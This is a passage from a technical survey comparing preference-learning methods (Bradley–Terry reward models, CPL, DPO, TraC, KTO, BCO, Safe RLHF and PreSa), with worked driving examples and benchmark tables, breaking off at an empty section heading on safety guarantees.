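Developers fit a reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(\tau^+) - r(\tau^-))$, where $\tau^+$ is the preferred item and $\tau^-$ the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The reward model is therefore part of a classifier of pairs. What it can learn depends on the source of the rejected items, such as the current policy, an earlier version of it or a deliberately adversarial generator. In a driving task, for example, if every rejected trajectory ends in a crash, the model can't learn from the comparisons to tell smooth driving from jerky driving.

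*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out assumptions about human judges that lead to this formula. Each answer has a fixed true value. Each judge perceives that value with a personal error and always picks the answer that looks better to them. The difference between a judge's errors on the two answers follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is the model Thurstone proposed in 1927.

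They also point out that reward models are trained on very few comparisons per answer. On one public chatbot leaderboard, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each, which is enough to estimate each model's strength separately. In training data for a reward model, each answer typically appears in a single comparison. That gives $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ answers, while estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$. The reward model therefore has to predict rewards from the features of an answer, so that what it learns from one pair applies to others. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can do this with an error that shrinks as the data grow, provided that the true reward is smooth enough and training comes close to the best fit.

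### Return and regret

The reward of a clip of behaviour has to be built from its steps, usually as the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), in which people prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning the one that loses less compared with the best possible behaviour. Regret is the negative of the total advantage of the clip's actions.

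The two models can predict that people will choose different clips. Suppose a car is four blocks from its depot. Each block takes one minute, except the first block towards the depot, which takes two because of roadworks. The reward is −1 per minute, so the best possible total from this position is −5. In one clip, the car drives two blocks towards the depot, and in the other it drives two blocks away.

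| | Towards the depot | Away from the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Return within the clip | −3 | −2 |
| Best possible return after the clip | −2 | −7 |
| Best possible return before the clip | −5 | −5 |
| Total advantage | 0 | −4 |

The car that drives away earns more reward within the clip because it avoids the roadworks. The probability that a viewer prefers the car heading for the depot is 0.27 under the return model and 0.98 under the regret model.

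The last row of the table follows from a general formula. Without chance or discounting, the advantage of a step is its reward plus the change in the value $V^*$ of the car's position. The values in between cancel when the steps are added up, which leaves

$$\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t) = R(\tau) + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

If two clips have the same start and both run to the end of the episode, their start values are equal and their end values are zero. The models then give the same preferences, a result that appears in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). The choice of model matters most for short clips, because they usually end before the consequences of the actions they show.

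Knox and colleagues found that the regret model described real human preferences better than partial return and led to better learned rewards. They left tests with deep networks to later work. Hejna and colleagues note that earlier regret-based algorithms had worked only in simple grid worlds.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

Under the regret model, a comparison gives information about advantages, and an advantage is a log ratio of action probabilities under the best policy. Hejna and colleagues combined these two facts in Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL). They start from the probability that a person prefers one segment to another:

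$$P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau^+}\gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\tau^-}\gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Replacing each advantage with $\alpha \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ turns each sum into the score $z_\theta$ that TraC uses. The negative logarithm of the probability then gives a loss for the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(z_\theta(\tau^+) - z_\theta(\tau^-)\big)$$

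CPL needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. A network that outputs advantages directly would have to satisfy a normalization condition in every state, but CPL trains a policy, whose probabilities satisfy it automatically. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the best policy if it has unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model and a sufficiently flexible network.

Their main version omits the reference policy and uses $\alpha \log \pi_\theta$. When segments have equal length, this is equivalent to using a uniform reference policy. A variant in their appendix uses a cloned reference policy and has the same score as TraC.

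With limited data, the pairwise loss constrains the policy too little, as in the earlier example with three actions. A policy that gives the two segments log-probabilities of −10 and −12 has a loss of 0.13 at $\alpha = 1$. A policy that gives them −110 and −112 has the same loss, although it is far less likely to take the actions in either segment. Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's score by a number between 0 and 1. With a multiplier of 0.5, the two losses become 4 and 54, so training favours the policy that stays closer to the data.

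*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for language models, is the one-step case. The state is the prompt $x$, and the whole answer $y$ counts as a single action. Its advantage is then $r(x,y) - V^*(x)$. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $V^*(x)$ cancels and the return and regret models agree. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

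The cancellation is useful because computing $V^*(x)$ would require summing over every possible answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise proves that adding a constant to all of a reward model's rewards for one prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged.

### How well CPL worked

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or picking an object out of a bin. They trained policies to a success rate of about 50%, recorded 2,500 episodes from each, and cut out 64-step segments. They compared segments using estimates of regret from an expert policy with a 100% success rate. The sparse datasets had 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, while the dense ones had 2,500 segments and compared every pair, for a total of about 3.1 million comparisons.

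CPL's main competitor, P-IQL, fits a reward model to the comparisons and then applies an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks with sparse data, and it did better still with dense data. When the policies used camera images, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one if the comparisons were dense, but the two were about equal if they were sparse. CPL trained in 10.2 hours with 2.1 million parameters, while P-IQL took 16.5 hours and used 9.6 million. A standard online algorithm could not consistently beat CPL, even with 3.84 million additional simulator steps.

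These comparisons suited CPL because they came from the regret model it assumes, but they did not obviously disadvantage P-IQL. Hejna and colleagues prove that using the optimal advantage as a reward leads to the same best policy as the original reward, so a two-stage method can wrongly treat advantages as rewards and still reach the right policy.

A smaller test used 100 or 500 comparisons by real people, on recordings of two simulated walking and hopping robots. CPL needed some help here. A separate model first learned to predict the human choices and then labelled many more pairs. Preference Transformer differs from P-IQL in using a transformer as its reward model. Higher scores are better:

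| Recorded data | Human comparisons | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preferences in the second dataset did not follow the regret model, because a single person gave them using rules planned in advance.

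Later results for safety are also mixed. CPL was safe on only four of Haroon and Fleming's 15 tasks, possibly because the comparisons came from the simulator's cost function. If that function counted only the cost inside each segment, a car speeding towards a junction would have looked as safe as one slowing down, and the comparisons would have violated CPL's main assumption. Gong and colleagues still used CPL's loss for the reward half of PreSa in 2026.

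### What changes without the pairs

TraC uses the same score as CPL but evaluates each trajectory separately instead of in pairs. For a trajectory with score $z$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$ if the trajectory is desirable and $-\log\sigma(-z)$ if it is undesirable. This is equivalent to a Bradley–Terry comparison with a fixed alternative whose score is 0, where desirable trajectories should be preferred to the alternative and undesirable ones should not. A trajectory has a score of 0 when the policy and the reference are equally likely to produce it.

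A short calculation connects the two losses. For a desirable trajectory with score $a$ and an undesirable one with score $b$,

$$\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}+e^{b}+e^{b-a}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+e^{b-a}} = \sigma(a-b)$$

Taking negative logarithms shows that the sum of the two single losses is at least as large as the pairwise loss. With equal weights, a low TraC loss therefore guarantees a low average pairwise loss over all pairs of desirable and undesirable trajectories.

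A low pairwise loss does not guarantee a low TraC loss. Suppose a clean drive has a score of 5 and a crash has a score of 3. The pairwise loss is only 0.13 because the clean drive scores well above the crash. But a score of 3 means that training has made the crash more likely than it was under the reference policy. TraC's loss on the crash is 3.05, and its update pushes the crash's score down with a strength of 0.95, compared with 0.12 for the pairwise loss. This is a safety advantage of judging trajectories one at a time.

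Dropping the pairs also changes the policy that training aims for. In the earlier amber-light example, the reference policy braked half the time, and drivers braked in 80% of the desirable episodes and 20% of the undesirable ones. With braking as action A, driving on as action B, and $\alpha$ and $\eta$ both 1, the training methods compare as follows:

| Training method | Probability of A in the best policy |
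|---|---|
| Cloning the desirable set | 0.80 |
| TraC's loss | 0.89 |
| Pairwise loss on random desirable–undesirable pairs | 0.94 |
| TraC's loss with a free offset | 0.94 |

In a random pair, the probability that the desirable episode contains A and the undesirable one contains B is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In the remaining 32% of pairs, both episodes contain the same action, so their scores are equal and these pairs do not affect training. A is therefore preferred to B 16 times as often as B is to A, and the policy that matches these odds takes A with probability 16/17, or about 0.94.

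TraC's loss stops at 0.89 because the policy cannot reach the ideal scores of 1.39 for A and −1.39 for B. The pairwise loss requires only that the scores differ by 2.77, which the policy can achieve with 0.63 for A and −2.14 for B.

The *offset* in the last row is a constant that training subtracts from every score before applying the sigmoid. An offset of about −0.75 moves 0.63 up to 1.39 and −2.14 up to −1.39, so TraC's loss reaches its ideal at the same policy as the pairwise loss. In a pair, any such constant disappears:

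$$(z(\tau^+) - b) - (z(\tau^-) - b) = z(\tau^+) - z(\tau^-)$$

The same reasoning applies beyond two actions. When each pair combines a random desirable trajectory with a random undesirable one, the optimal scores of any two trajectories differ by the difference in their log-frequency ratios, $\log(P_d/P_u)$. A classifier of single trajectories learns the same ratios, but its loss also depends on their absolute level. The setting $\eta$ adds the constant $\log\eta$ to every ideal score, so it cancels in the pairwise loss, which uses only differences between scores.

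0.94 is not necessarily a better answer than 0.89. At $\alpha = 0.2$, TraC's loss leads to a policy that takes B about once in 2,000 episodes, while the pairwise loss, or TraC's loss with a free offset, leads to one that takes B about once in a million. Leaving out the offset therefore limits how much the policy exaggerates an accidental difference between the sets, but it also weakens the correction when B really is dangerous. Methods for single labels, such as KTO, BCO and PreSa, differ in how they set this offset.

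A single offset also can't replace pairs that share a start. DPO cancels a different constant for every prompt, whereas random pairs of drives cancel only what all drives have in common. If the desirable drive had an easy start and the undesirable one a hard start, the effect of that difference doesn't cancel.

### Whether TraC's labels fit its score

The theory behind the score assumes that judgements reflect advantage, whereas TraC labels trajectories using cut-offs on return and cost. Gong and colleagues do not test whether these labels agree with advantage, but the formula for total advantage shows when they should.

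Suppose the environment is deterministic, $\gamma = 1$, and $R$ is the total of the reward the labels are meant to express. The end value of a complete drive is then zero, so its total advantage is $R(\tau) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$. If all drives start in the same state, ranking them by return is the same as ranking them by advantage, so a return cut-off puts the drives with higher total advantage in the desirable set, as the theory requires.

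Different starts break this agreement, as in the earlier example where a median cut rewarded luck. Chance events during the drive also break it, because an action's advantage depends on its expected consequences, whereas the recorded return also depends on whether another car happened to swerve. Cutting drives into segments creates a further mismatch, because a segment's total advantage depends on its own rewards and on where it starts and stops, while its label describes the whole drive. TraC used complete trajectories only in BulletGym, so its labels probably fit the theory best there.

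Using two cut-offs at once causes another problem. Suppose the reward behind the labels is the return minus a fixed price $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. In the earlier table of six drives with x and y both at 50, drive B (return 70, cost 9) is desirable. Drive C (return 50, cost 0) and drive E (return 110, cost 25) are undesirable. If all have the same start, B must have a higher total than both of the others:

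$$70 - 9\lambda > 50 \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda < 2.2 \qquad\qquad 70 - 9\lambda > 110 - 25\lambda \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda > 2.5$$

No weight on cost satisfies both conditions, so the labels can't come from the advantages of any reward that trades return against cost at a constant rate. With y at 0, as in BulletGym and the driving tasks, drive C drops out and any weight above 2.5 works. In SafetyGym, where y was 50, the policy may still separate the two sets because its implied reward can be any function of states and actions, but that reward need not resemble the recorded ones.

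Even with a single cut-off, the level can be wrong. TraC treats a score of 0 as the boundary, which corresponds to a return of exactly $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$. With the KL penalty and no chance, this value is

$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) = \alpha \log \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R(\tau)/\alpha}\big]$$

which is usually well above the average return of the reference policy. If half of the reference drives return 1 and half return 0, the average is 0.5, but at $\alpha = 0.2$ the value is 0.86. A rare drive with a return of 0.8 is much better than average and would pass most sensible cut-offs, yet its total advantage is negative. An offset could correct this mismatch, and in a comparison it would cancel.

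The labels are also less noisy than the theory assumes. Under Bradley–Terry, people disagree about half the time when two drives are nearly equal, whereas a rule with a budget of 10 always accepts a cost of 9.9 and always rejects 10.1. If the policy can separate the two sets perfectly, the labels don't determine how large the scores should be, and the scores keep growing as long as training continues. CPL has the same problem when comparisons never conflict. Hejna and colleagues give an example in which one action always wins, and the best policy gives the losing action zero probability.

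CPL's guarantee doesn't extend to TraC because the two methods use different kinds of labels. A weaker result still applies, namely that a policy's score is always the total advantage for some reward. The benchmark results support TraC better than its link to human preferences does.

### What each kind of data carries

A thousand drives form 499,500 pairs. If a reviewer labels 300 drives good and 700 bad, the labels determine which drive is better in 210,000 pairs. In the other 289,500, both drives have the same label, so the labels don't show which is better. TraC's weights restore part of the order within each class, but they come from the recorded returns, not the labels.

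Comparisons can supply the full order, but they take much more work than labels. A complete ranking of a thousand drives takes at least 8,530 comparisons, even if every answer is correct, and the reviewer must watch two drives for each comparison. Reward models avoid most of this work by generalizing from a sample, but labels are still needed to set the boundary of acceptable driving.

The two kinds of judgement work well together. If the drives are ranked correctly, a reviewer can find the boundary between desirable and undesirable drives with ten correct labels, by labelling the middle drive, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on.

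Reviewers also differ in how strict they are. In Sun and colleagues' model of human judges, underrating every answer by two points would not change a judge's comparisons, because the two points cancel. But it would lead the judge to reject more answers when labeling them one at a time. Single labels thus reflect an absolute standard, but that standard may vary between judges.

TraC needs no human effort for either kind of judgement, because the log already contains returns and costs. Gong and colleagues argue that when people have to judge safety, comparisons of cost are scarce and expensive, so PreSa uses single safety labels.

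### Reward models without Bradley–Terry

A reward model doesn't have to train on pairs, even when the data are comparisons. Sun and colleagues argue that it only needs to put answers in the right order. If the true rewards of three answers are 1, 2 and 3, a model that scores them 1, 4 and 9 still gives the same answer the highest score. They call this *order consistency* and show that Bradley–Terry is only one way to get it.

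Their alternative splits each comparison into two examples for an ordinary binary classifier, which learns to predict whether an answer won from that answer alone. The classifier's score serves as the reward. This resembles TraC's move from pairs to single trajectories, except that here the scoring model is separate from the policy. Sun and colleagues compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs covering six language models, two datasets and six levels of labelling noise. They report that the classification approach is effective, and it has the practical advantage of working with any off-the-shelf classifier.

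The classifier's scores have a different meaning, however, because an answer's chance of winning depends on the answers it is compared with. Suppose an easy prompt has two answers with true rewards of 5 and 4, and a hard prompt has two with rewards of 1 and 0. The answer worth 4 wins 27% of its comparisons and the answer worth 1 wins 73%. A classifier that learns these rates ranks the answers correctly within each prompt but puts the answer worth 1 above the one worth 4. Comparing answers across prompts could correct this, and Sun and colleagues argue that such comparisons lead to better reward models. DPO could not use them directly, because the value of the prompt would no longer cancel.

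Preserving the order of outcomes is enough for choosing the best of several finished answers, but not always for training a policy whose actions have uncertain results. Suppose one action always earns 0.6, and another earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The first has the higher average reward. Squaring the rewards keeps the order of the outcomes, but the averages become 0.36 and 0.5, so the second action now has the higher average. With a KL penalty, the size of the rewards also matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty's weight $\alpha$.

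### Rebuilding the pairs from good and bad sets

It is also possible to go the other way and turn a good set and a bad set back into pairs. Islam does this with hospital records in a method for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from recorded behaviour. The good set contains patients who avoided septic shock, and the bad set contains those who developed it. The method finds a reward that maximises

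$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}_d}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{D}_u} w_i\, w_j \log\sigma\big(J(\tau_i) - J(\tau_j)\big)$$

where $J$ is a trajectory's total reward, with more weight on some decisions than on others, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are weights for whole trajectories. Each good trajectory therefore competes against every bad one. Pairs in the wrong order have the most influence, because the update is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong winner.

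Islam prefers this to a simpler objective that raises the likelihood of the good trajectories and subtracts $\lambda$ times the likelihood of the bad ones. The two parts of that objective can conflict unpredictably, and $\lambda$ needs tuning. This is a good argument against plain subtraction, which has the instability that TraC was designed to avoid. It is weaker against TraC's own loss, which flattens out for each trajectory separately, although TraC does need a balance between the sets.

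Removing the bad trajectories from the reward learning made the resulting policies agree less with the recorded decisions of successful clinicians and students. The table measures agreement with the Jaccard score, which is 1 when the predicted and recorded decisions match exactly:

| Dataset | All good–bad pairs | Good trajectories only |
|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 0.794 | 0.540 |
| Christiana Care hospitals | 0.605 | 0.468 |
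| MIMIC-III intensive care | 0.890 | 0.776 |
| Tutoring software | 0.633 | 0.623 |

The three drops on clinical data are large, but removing either of the method's other two main components lowered the scores by almost as much. On the Mayo data, for example, the three versions with one component removed scored between 0.540 and 0.558. The gain seems to depend on the whole combination, and it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much of it comes from the pairs.

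The pairs also mix patients with different starting risks. Islam separates high-risk from low-risk patients when weighting individual decisions, but the sum over pairs still compares a low-risk patient who stayed well with a high-risk patient who went into shock. Comparing a drive from an easy start with one from a hard start has the same problem. Restricting the sum to pairs with similar risk would reduce it.

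All of these scores measure agreement with past decisions, so they do not show whether patients would do better under the learned policy. The experiment also removed the bad trajectories altogether instead of using them one at a time. The result supports learning from failures, but testing the effect of pairing would require training on the same two sets with a loss like TraC's.

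## How the method relates to learning from single good-or-bad labels

People often judge one item at a time, as when a chatbot user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer or a fleet manager marks a drive as dangerous. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, note that such labels are abundant, while comparisons of two answers to the same prompt are costly to collect. Researchers have developed several losses for single labels. These losses use the same kind of score as TraC, a log ratio between the policy and a reference policy, but they differ in their shape and in the offset they subtract from each score.

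### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) in 2024. It is named after the psychologists who developed *prospect theory*, an account of how people value uncertain gains and losses. In this theory, people judge an outcome relative to a reference point. An extra unit of gain or loss matters less the further it lies from that point, and losses matter more than equal gains.

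KTO builds these ideas into a value function. For an answer with score $z$, which is $\alpha$ times its log ratio, the value and the loss are

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(z-b) & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(b-z) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}[\lambda - v]$$

where $\lambda$ is whichever of the two weights applies. The offset $b$ is the reference point. In KTO it equals $\alpha$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which is the average score of the policy's own answers. A desirable answer therefore counts as a gain only if its score is above that average. At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical and $b$ is 0. As the policy moves away, $b$ rises. Training treats $b$ as a constant when it computes the gradient.

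Computing $b$ exactly would require sampling many answers from the policy for every prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. Jindal and colleagues, who apply KTO to language models that refine a whole text in parallel, use the average score of the current training batch. They prove that, of all offsets shared by a batch, this average minimises the noise in the centred scores.

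TraC's weights for the two sets come from KTO, but TraC did not adopt KTO's loss or its reference point.

### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung and colleagues, in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), keep the log loss. Their method, BCO, trains a classifier on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, with the same log ratio as its score. They show that this classifier's loss is an upper bound on the loss of DPO, the pairwise method for language models. For a desirable answer with score $a$, an undesirable one with score $c$ and any offset $b$,

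$$-\log\sigma(a-b)-\log\sigma(b-c) = \log\big(1+e^{c-a}+e^{b-a}+e^{c-b}\big) \;\ge\; \log\big(1+e^{c-a}\big) = -\log\sigma(a-c)$$

The right-hand side is the pairwise loss. The gap comes from the two extra terms, which are smallest when $b$ lies halfway between $a$ and $c$. BCO therefore averages the scores within each set and uses the midpoint of the two averages as its offset, which Jung and colleagues call a *reward shift*.

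In the earlier example of a clean drive with a score of 5 and a crash with a score of 3, the pairwise loss is 0.13. The two single-label losses add up to 3.06 without an offset and to 0.63 with an offset of 4. The offset tightens the bound, but it also weakens the push against the crash from 0.95 to 0.27. An offset that brings single-label learning closer to pairwise learning therefore reduces its safety advantage.

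Responses with a thumbs-up may also come from different kinds of prompts than those with a thumbs-down, just as good and bad drives can start differently. BCO corrects for this by reweighting the examples so that both sets cover similar prompts, but TraC has no such correction.

The losses for a single example look like this:

| Method | Loss if desirable | Loss if undesirable | Offset $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
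| TraC | $-\lambda_d\,w\log\sigma(z)$ | $-\lambda_u\,w\log\sigma(-z)$ | none |
| KTO | $\lambda_D\,(1-\sigma(z-b))$ | $\lambda_U\,(1-\sigma(b-z))$ | $\alpha$ times the KL divergence |
| BCO | $-\log\sigma(z-b)$ | $-\log\sigma(b-z)$ | midpoint of the two sets' average scores |

Apart from its weights, TraC's loss is BCO's loss with the offset fixed at 0, applied to trajectories instead of answers.

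The choice of loss changes which policy is best. In the amber-light example, with equal weights and $\alpha = 1$, TraC's best policy brakes 89% of the time. BCO's midpoint offset is about −0.75, the value that makes single labels equivalent to random pairs, so its best policy brakes 94% of the time. KTO's best policy always brakes, because most of the labels favour braking and the minority labels never have enough influence under its loss to keep the probability of braking below 1. This is useful if the minority labels are mistakes, but if driving on was sometimes the right choice, the policy never makes it.

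### Labels that the policy contradicts

The two kinds of loss differ most on examples where the policy's score disagrees with the label. The table gives the strength of the push from a desirable example, with the offset at 0 and all weights equal to 1:

| Score | Log loss (TraC, BCO) | Sigmoid loss (KTO) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
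| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

At a score of −4, the log loss has a gradient with respect to the score about 56 times as large as that of the sigmoid loss. Suppose the desirable set has 1,000 drives, including 50 mislabelled crashes, and the policy has learned to tell good driving from crashes, so the 950 good drives score 4 and the crashes score −4. The crashes then supply 74% of the total gradient magnitude under the log loss, which trains the policy to crash, but only 5% under the sigmoid loss.

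The sigmoid loss has the same effect on correctly labelled drives that the policy badly misjudges, and their scores alone don't separate them from labelling errors. The log loss is therefore better when labels are reliable and the hard cases matter, and the sigmoid loss is better when confident disagreements between the policy and the labels are mostly labelling errors. The choice matters less if scores stay small, as they may with short segments and a low temperature. At a score of −0.5, the pushes are 0.62 for the log loss and 0.24 for the sigmoid loss, not much further apart than at 0.

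Fading influence also explains why KTO's loss needs a moving offset. Suppose training drives a safe segment's score to −5 and an unsafe one's to −7. Without an offset, the sigmoid loss pushes their scores with strengths of 0.007 and 0.001, and learning almost stops. With an offset of −6, the scores become 1 and −1, and both strengths are 0.20. TraC can work without an offset because its log loss would still push the safe segment's score up with a strength of 0.99.

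### Safety labels in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues combined comparisons with single labels in *Safe RLHF* (2024), which trains chatbots to be both helpful and harmless. People compare two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness, and they also label each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model. The harmfulness comparisons train a cost model, which also learns from the safety labels through the loss

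$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big)$$

where $y_1$ is the more harmful answer and $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term teaches the model which answer is worse. The other two place the boundary of acceptable behaviour at a cost of 0, which comparisons alone cannot do. Reinforcement learning then maximises the reward under a limit on cost, with a Lagrange multiplier.

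Gong and colleagues argue that this design suits chatbots better than robots or cars. When a policy makes hundreds of decisions in sequence, errors in the reward and cost models accumulate and distort the reinforcement learning that follows. Their 2026 method, PreSa, therefore trains the policy directly from both kinds of feedback.

### PreSa: comparisons for reward, labels for safety

PreSa's data consist of pairs of segments. For each pair, someone says which segment does the task better and whether each one is safe. The comparisons train the policy through the pairwise loss of Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), while the safety labels impose a condition on the policy:

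$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(z_\theta(\tau^+)-z_\theta(\tau^-)\big)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(y\,(z'_\theta(\tau)-b)\big)\big] \ge p_{\min}$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one, and $b$ is the average score over the data. Both scores come from the same policy, but $z'$ has its own temperature. The condition requires the policy, used as a classifier, to give the correct safety label an average probability of at least $p_{\min}$. Gong and colleagues set $p_{\min}$ to 0.95 in BulletGym, so a safe segment must score at least 2.94 above $b$ to reach that probability on its own.

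PreSa enforces this condition with a multiplier, which brings back the min-max game that TraC avoided. Training can compute the classification probabilities directly from the data, so it avoids the trouble of estimating future costs. The delay between the policy and the multiplier remains, however, and Gong and colleagues list the difficulty of the constrained optimization among the method's limitations. Wrong labels may make the optimization harder. If 10% of the labels were flipped, a perfect classifier would match only 90% of them, so without the set weights the policy could not reach 0.95 unless it also learned the errors. The multiplier would keep rising, and the reward comparisons would have less and less influence on training.

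### What separate feedback adds

The most informative baseline is Binary Alignment, which merges the two judgements into a single label. A segment is good if it is safe and preferred to its partner, and bad otherwise. The policy then learns from these labels using only PreSa's safety loss. On the four BulletGym tasks that Gong and colleagues highlight, PreSa averaged a reward of 0.28 and a normalized cost of 0.29, against 0.06 and 1.70 for Binary Alignment. On the ten SafetyGym tasks they highlight, they report an average reward of 0.22 and cost of 0.78 for PreSa, against 0.10 and 0.82 for Binary Alignment. However, PreSa's ten costs in their table average 0.89, which would make it slightly less safe than Binary Alignment.

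The results on all 38 tasks of the DSRL benchmark are less favourable to PreSa. Each cell gives average reward and cost:

| Method | SafetyGym | BulletGym | MetaDrive | Safe tasks (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.51 | 31 |
| Binary Alignment | 0.03 / 1.22 | 0.23 / 1.27 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 28 |
| Clone of safe segments | 0.38 / 1.34 | 0.53 / 2.11 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 21 |
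| Safe RLHF with CDT | 0.32 / 1.70 | 0.59 / 1.49 | 0.37 / 1.25 | 12 |

The last row shows an adaptation of Safe RLHF that trains the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), the sequence model from the earlier comparisons, on the learned rewards and costs. PreSa was safe on the most tasks, but in SafetyGym its average cost exceeded the budget and matched Binary Alignment's. Separate feedback mostly improved reward there. In the driving tasks, Binary Alignment was very safe because its policies earned almost no reward.

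Binary Alignment gives a safe segment the same label as a crash if the segment it was paired with was slightly faster, and it gives a crawling car a good label if its partner crawled even more slowly. TraC also combines reward and safety into one label, yet it averaged 0.61 and 0.52 in BulletGym. It has exact returns and costs, and it ranks each safe drive against all the others instead of one random partner. Combining two judgements into one label can therefore work if the label depends on a common standard.

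Gong and colleagues say that PreSa matches or surpasses methods trained on the true rewards and costs. But across all the SafetyGym tasks, a policy cloned from safe trajectories, which needs only the true costs, did better than PreSa, with a reward of 0.34 and a cost of 0.75. Across the BulletGym tasks, the cloned policy earned a reward of 0.52 at almost the same cost as PreSa. PreSa was ahead only on the driving tasks.

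PreSa doesn't seem to need all 10,000 pairs. In BulletGym, its average cost was 2.01 with 100 pairs, 1.09 with 500 and 0.84 with 2,000, close to the 0.81 it reached with the full set. But it does need pairs in which the preferred segment is unsafe. When Gong and colleagues removed all of these, including pairs where both segments were unsafe, the average reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and the cost rose to 1.77. The policy can apparently still learn how to make progress from a fast but dangerous drive.

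### How sensitive PreSa is to its settings

Removing the offset raised PreSa's average cost in BulletGym from 0.81 to 1.93, as expected for a loss whose influence fades at high and low scores. It also raised the average reward from 0.41 to 0.53, so the policies became faster and more dangerous.

The balance between the sets mattered even more. In BulletGym, the reported results use $\eta = 0.1$, which gives the unsafe segments ten times the total weight of the safe ones. With equal total weights, the cost was 2.42. In SafetyGym, however, Gong and colleagues used $\eta = 2$, which gives the safe segments twice the total weight of the unsafe ones. When Jindal and colleagues varied the mix of chatbot ratings, they also found that desirable examples helped more than undesirable ones.

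Lowering the threshold $p_{\min}$ from 0.95 to 0.85 doubled the average BulletGym cost to 1.68, and lowering it to 0.55 raised the cost to 2.54. Gong and colleagues take this as evidence that the threshold controls safety, and they describe PreSa as robust to its two temperatures. But every other value they tried for the temperatures, the balance or the threshold put the BulletGym average over budget. AntCircle raises all but one of these averages, since PreSa's cost there was already 3.78, but a company that couldn't test policies in a simulator would still struggle to find the one combination that worked.

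### The test with human judges

Gong and colleagues also collected feedback from people on two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. The labellers gave safety labels, preferences about task completion, and *general preferences* that covered both safety and task completion. They gave each type in a separate pass so that one judgement would not influence the next. PreSa learned from the first two types, and CPL learned from the general preferences. Evaluators then judged the resulting drives without knowing which method had produced them.

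| Method | Intersection, safe | U-turn, safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 87% | 83% | 85% |
| CPL, general preferences | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Safe RLHF with CDT | 70% | 55% | 63% |

The test used 10 trajectories per method and three random seeds. If that means 30 drives per task, PreSa was safe in 51 of 60 drives and CPL in 46. If the two methods were equally safe, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four. PreSa also learned from three judgements per pair (one preference and two safety labels), while CPL learned from one. The result is encouraging but doesn't show whether separating the judgements helps more than collecting the same number of general preferences.

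### What the safety guarantee covers

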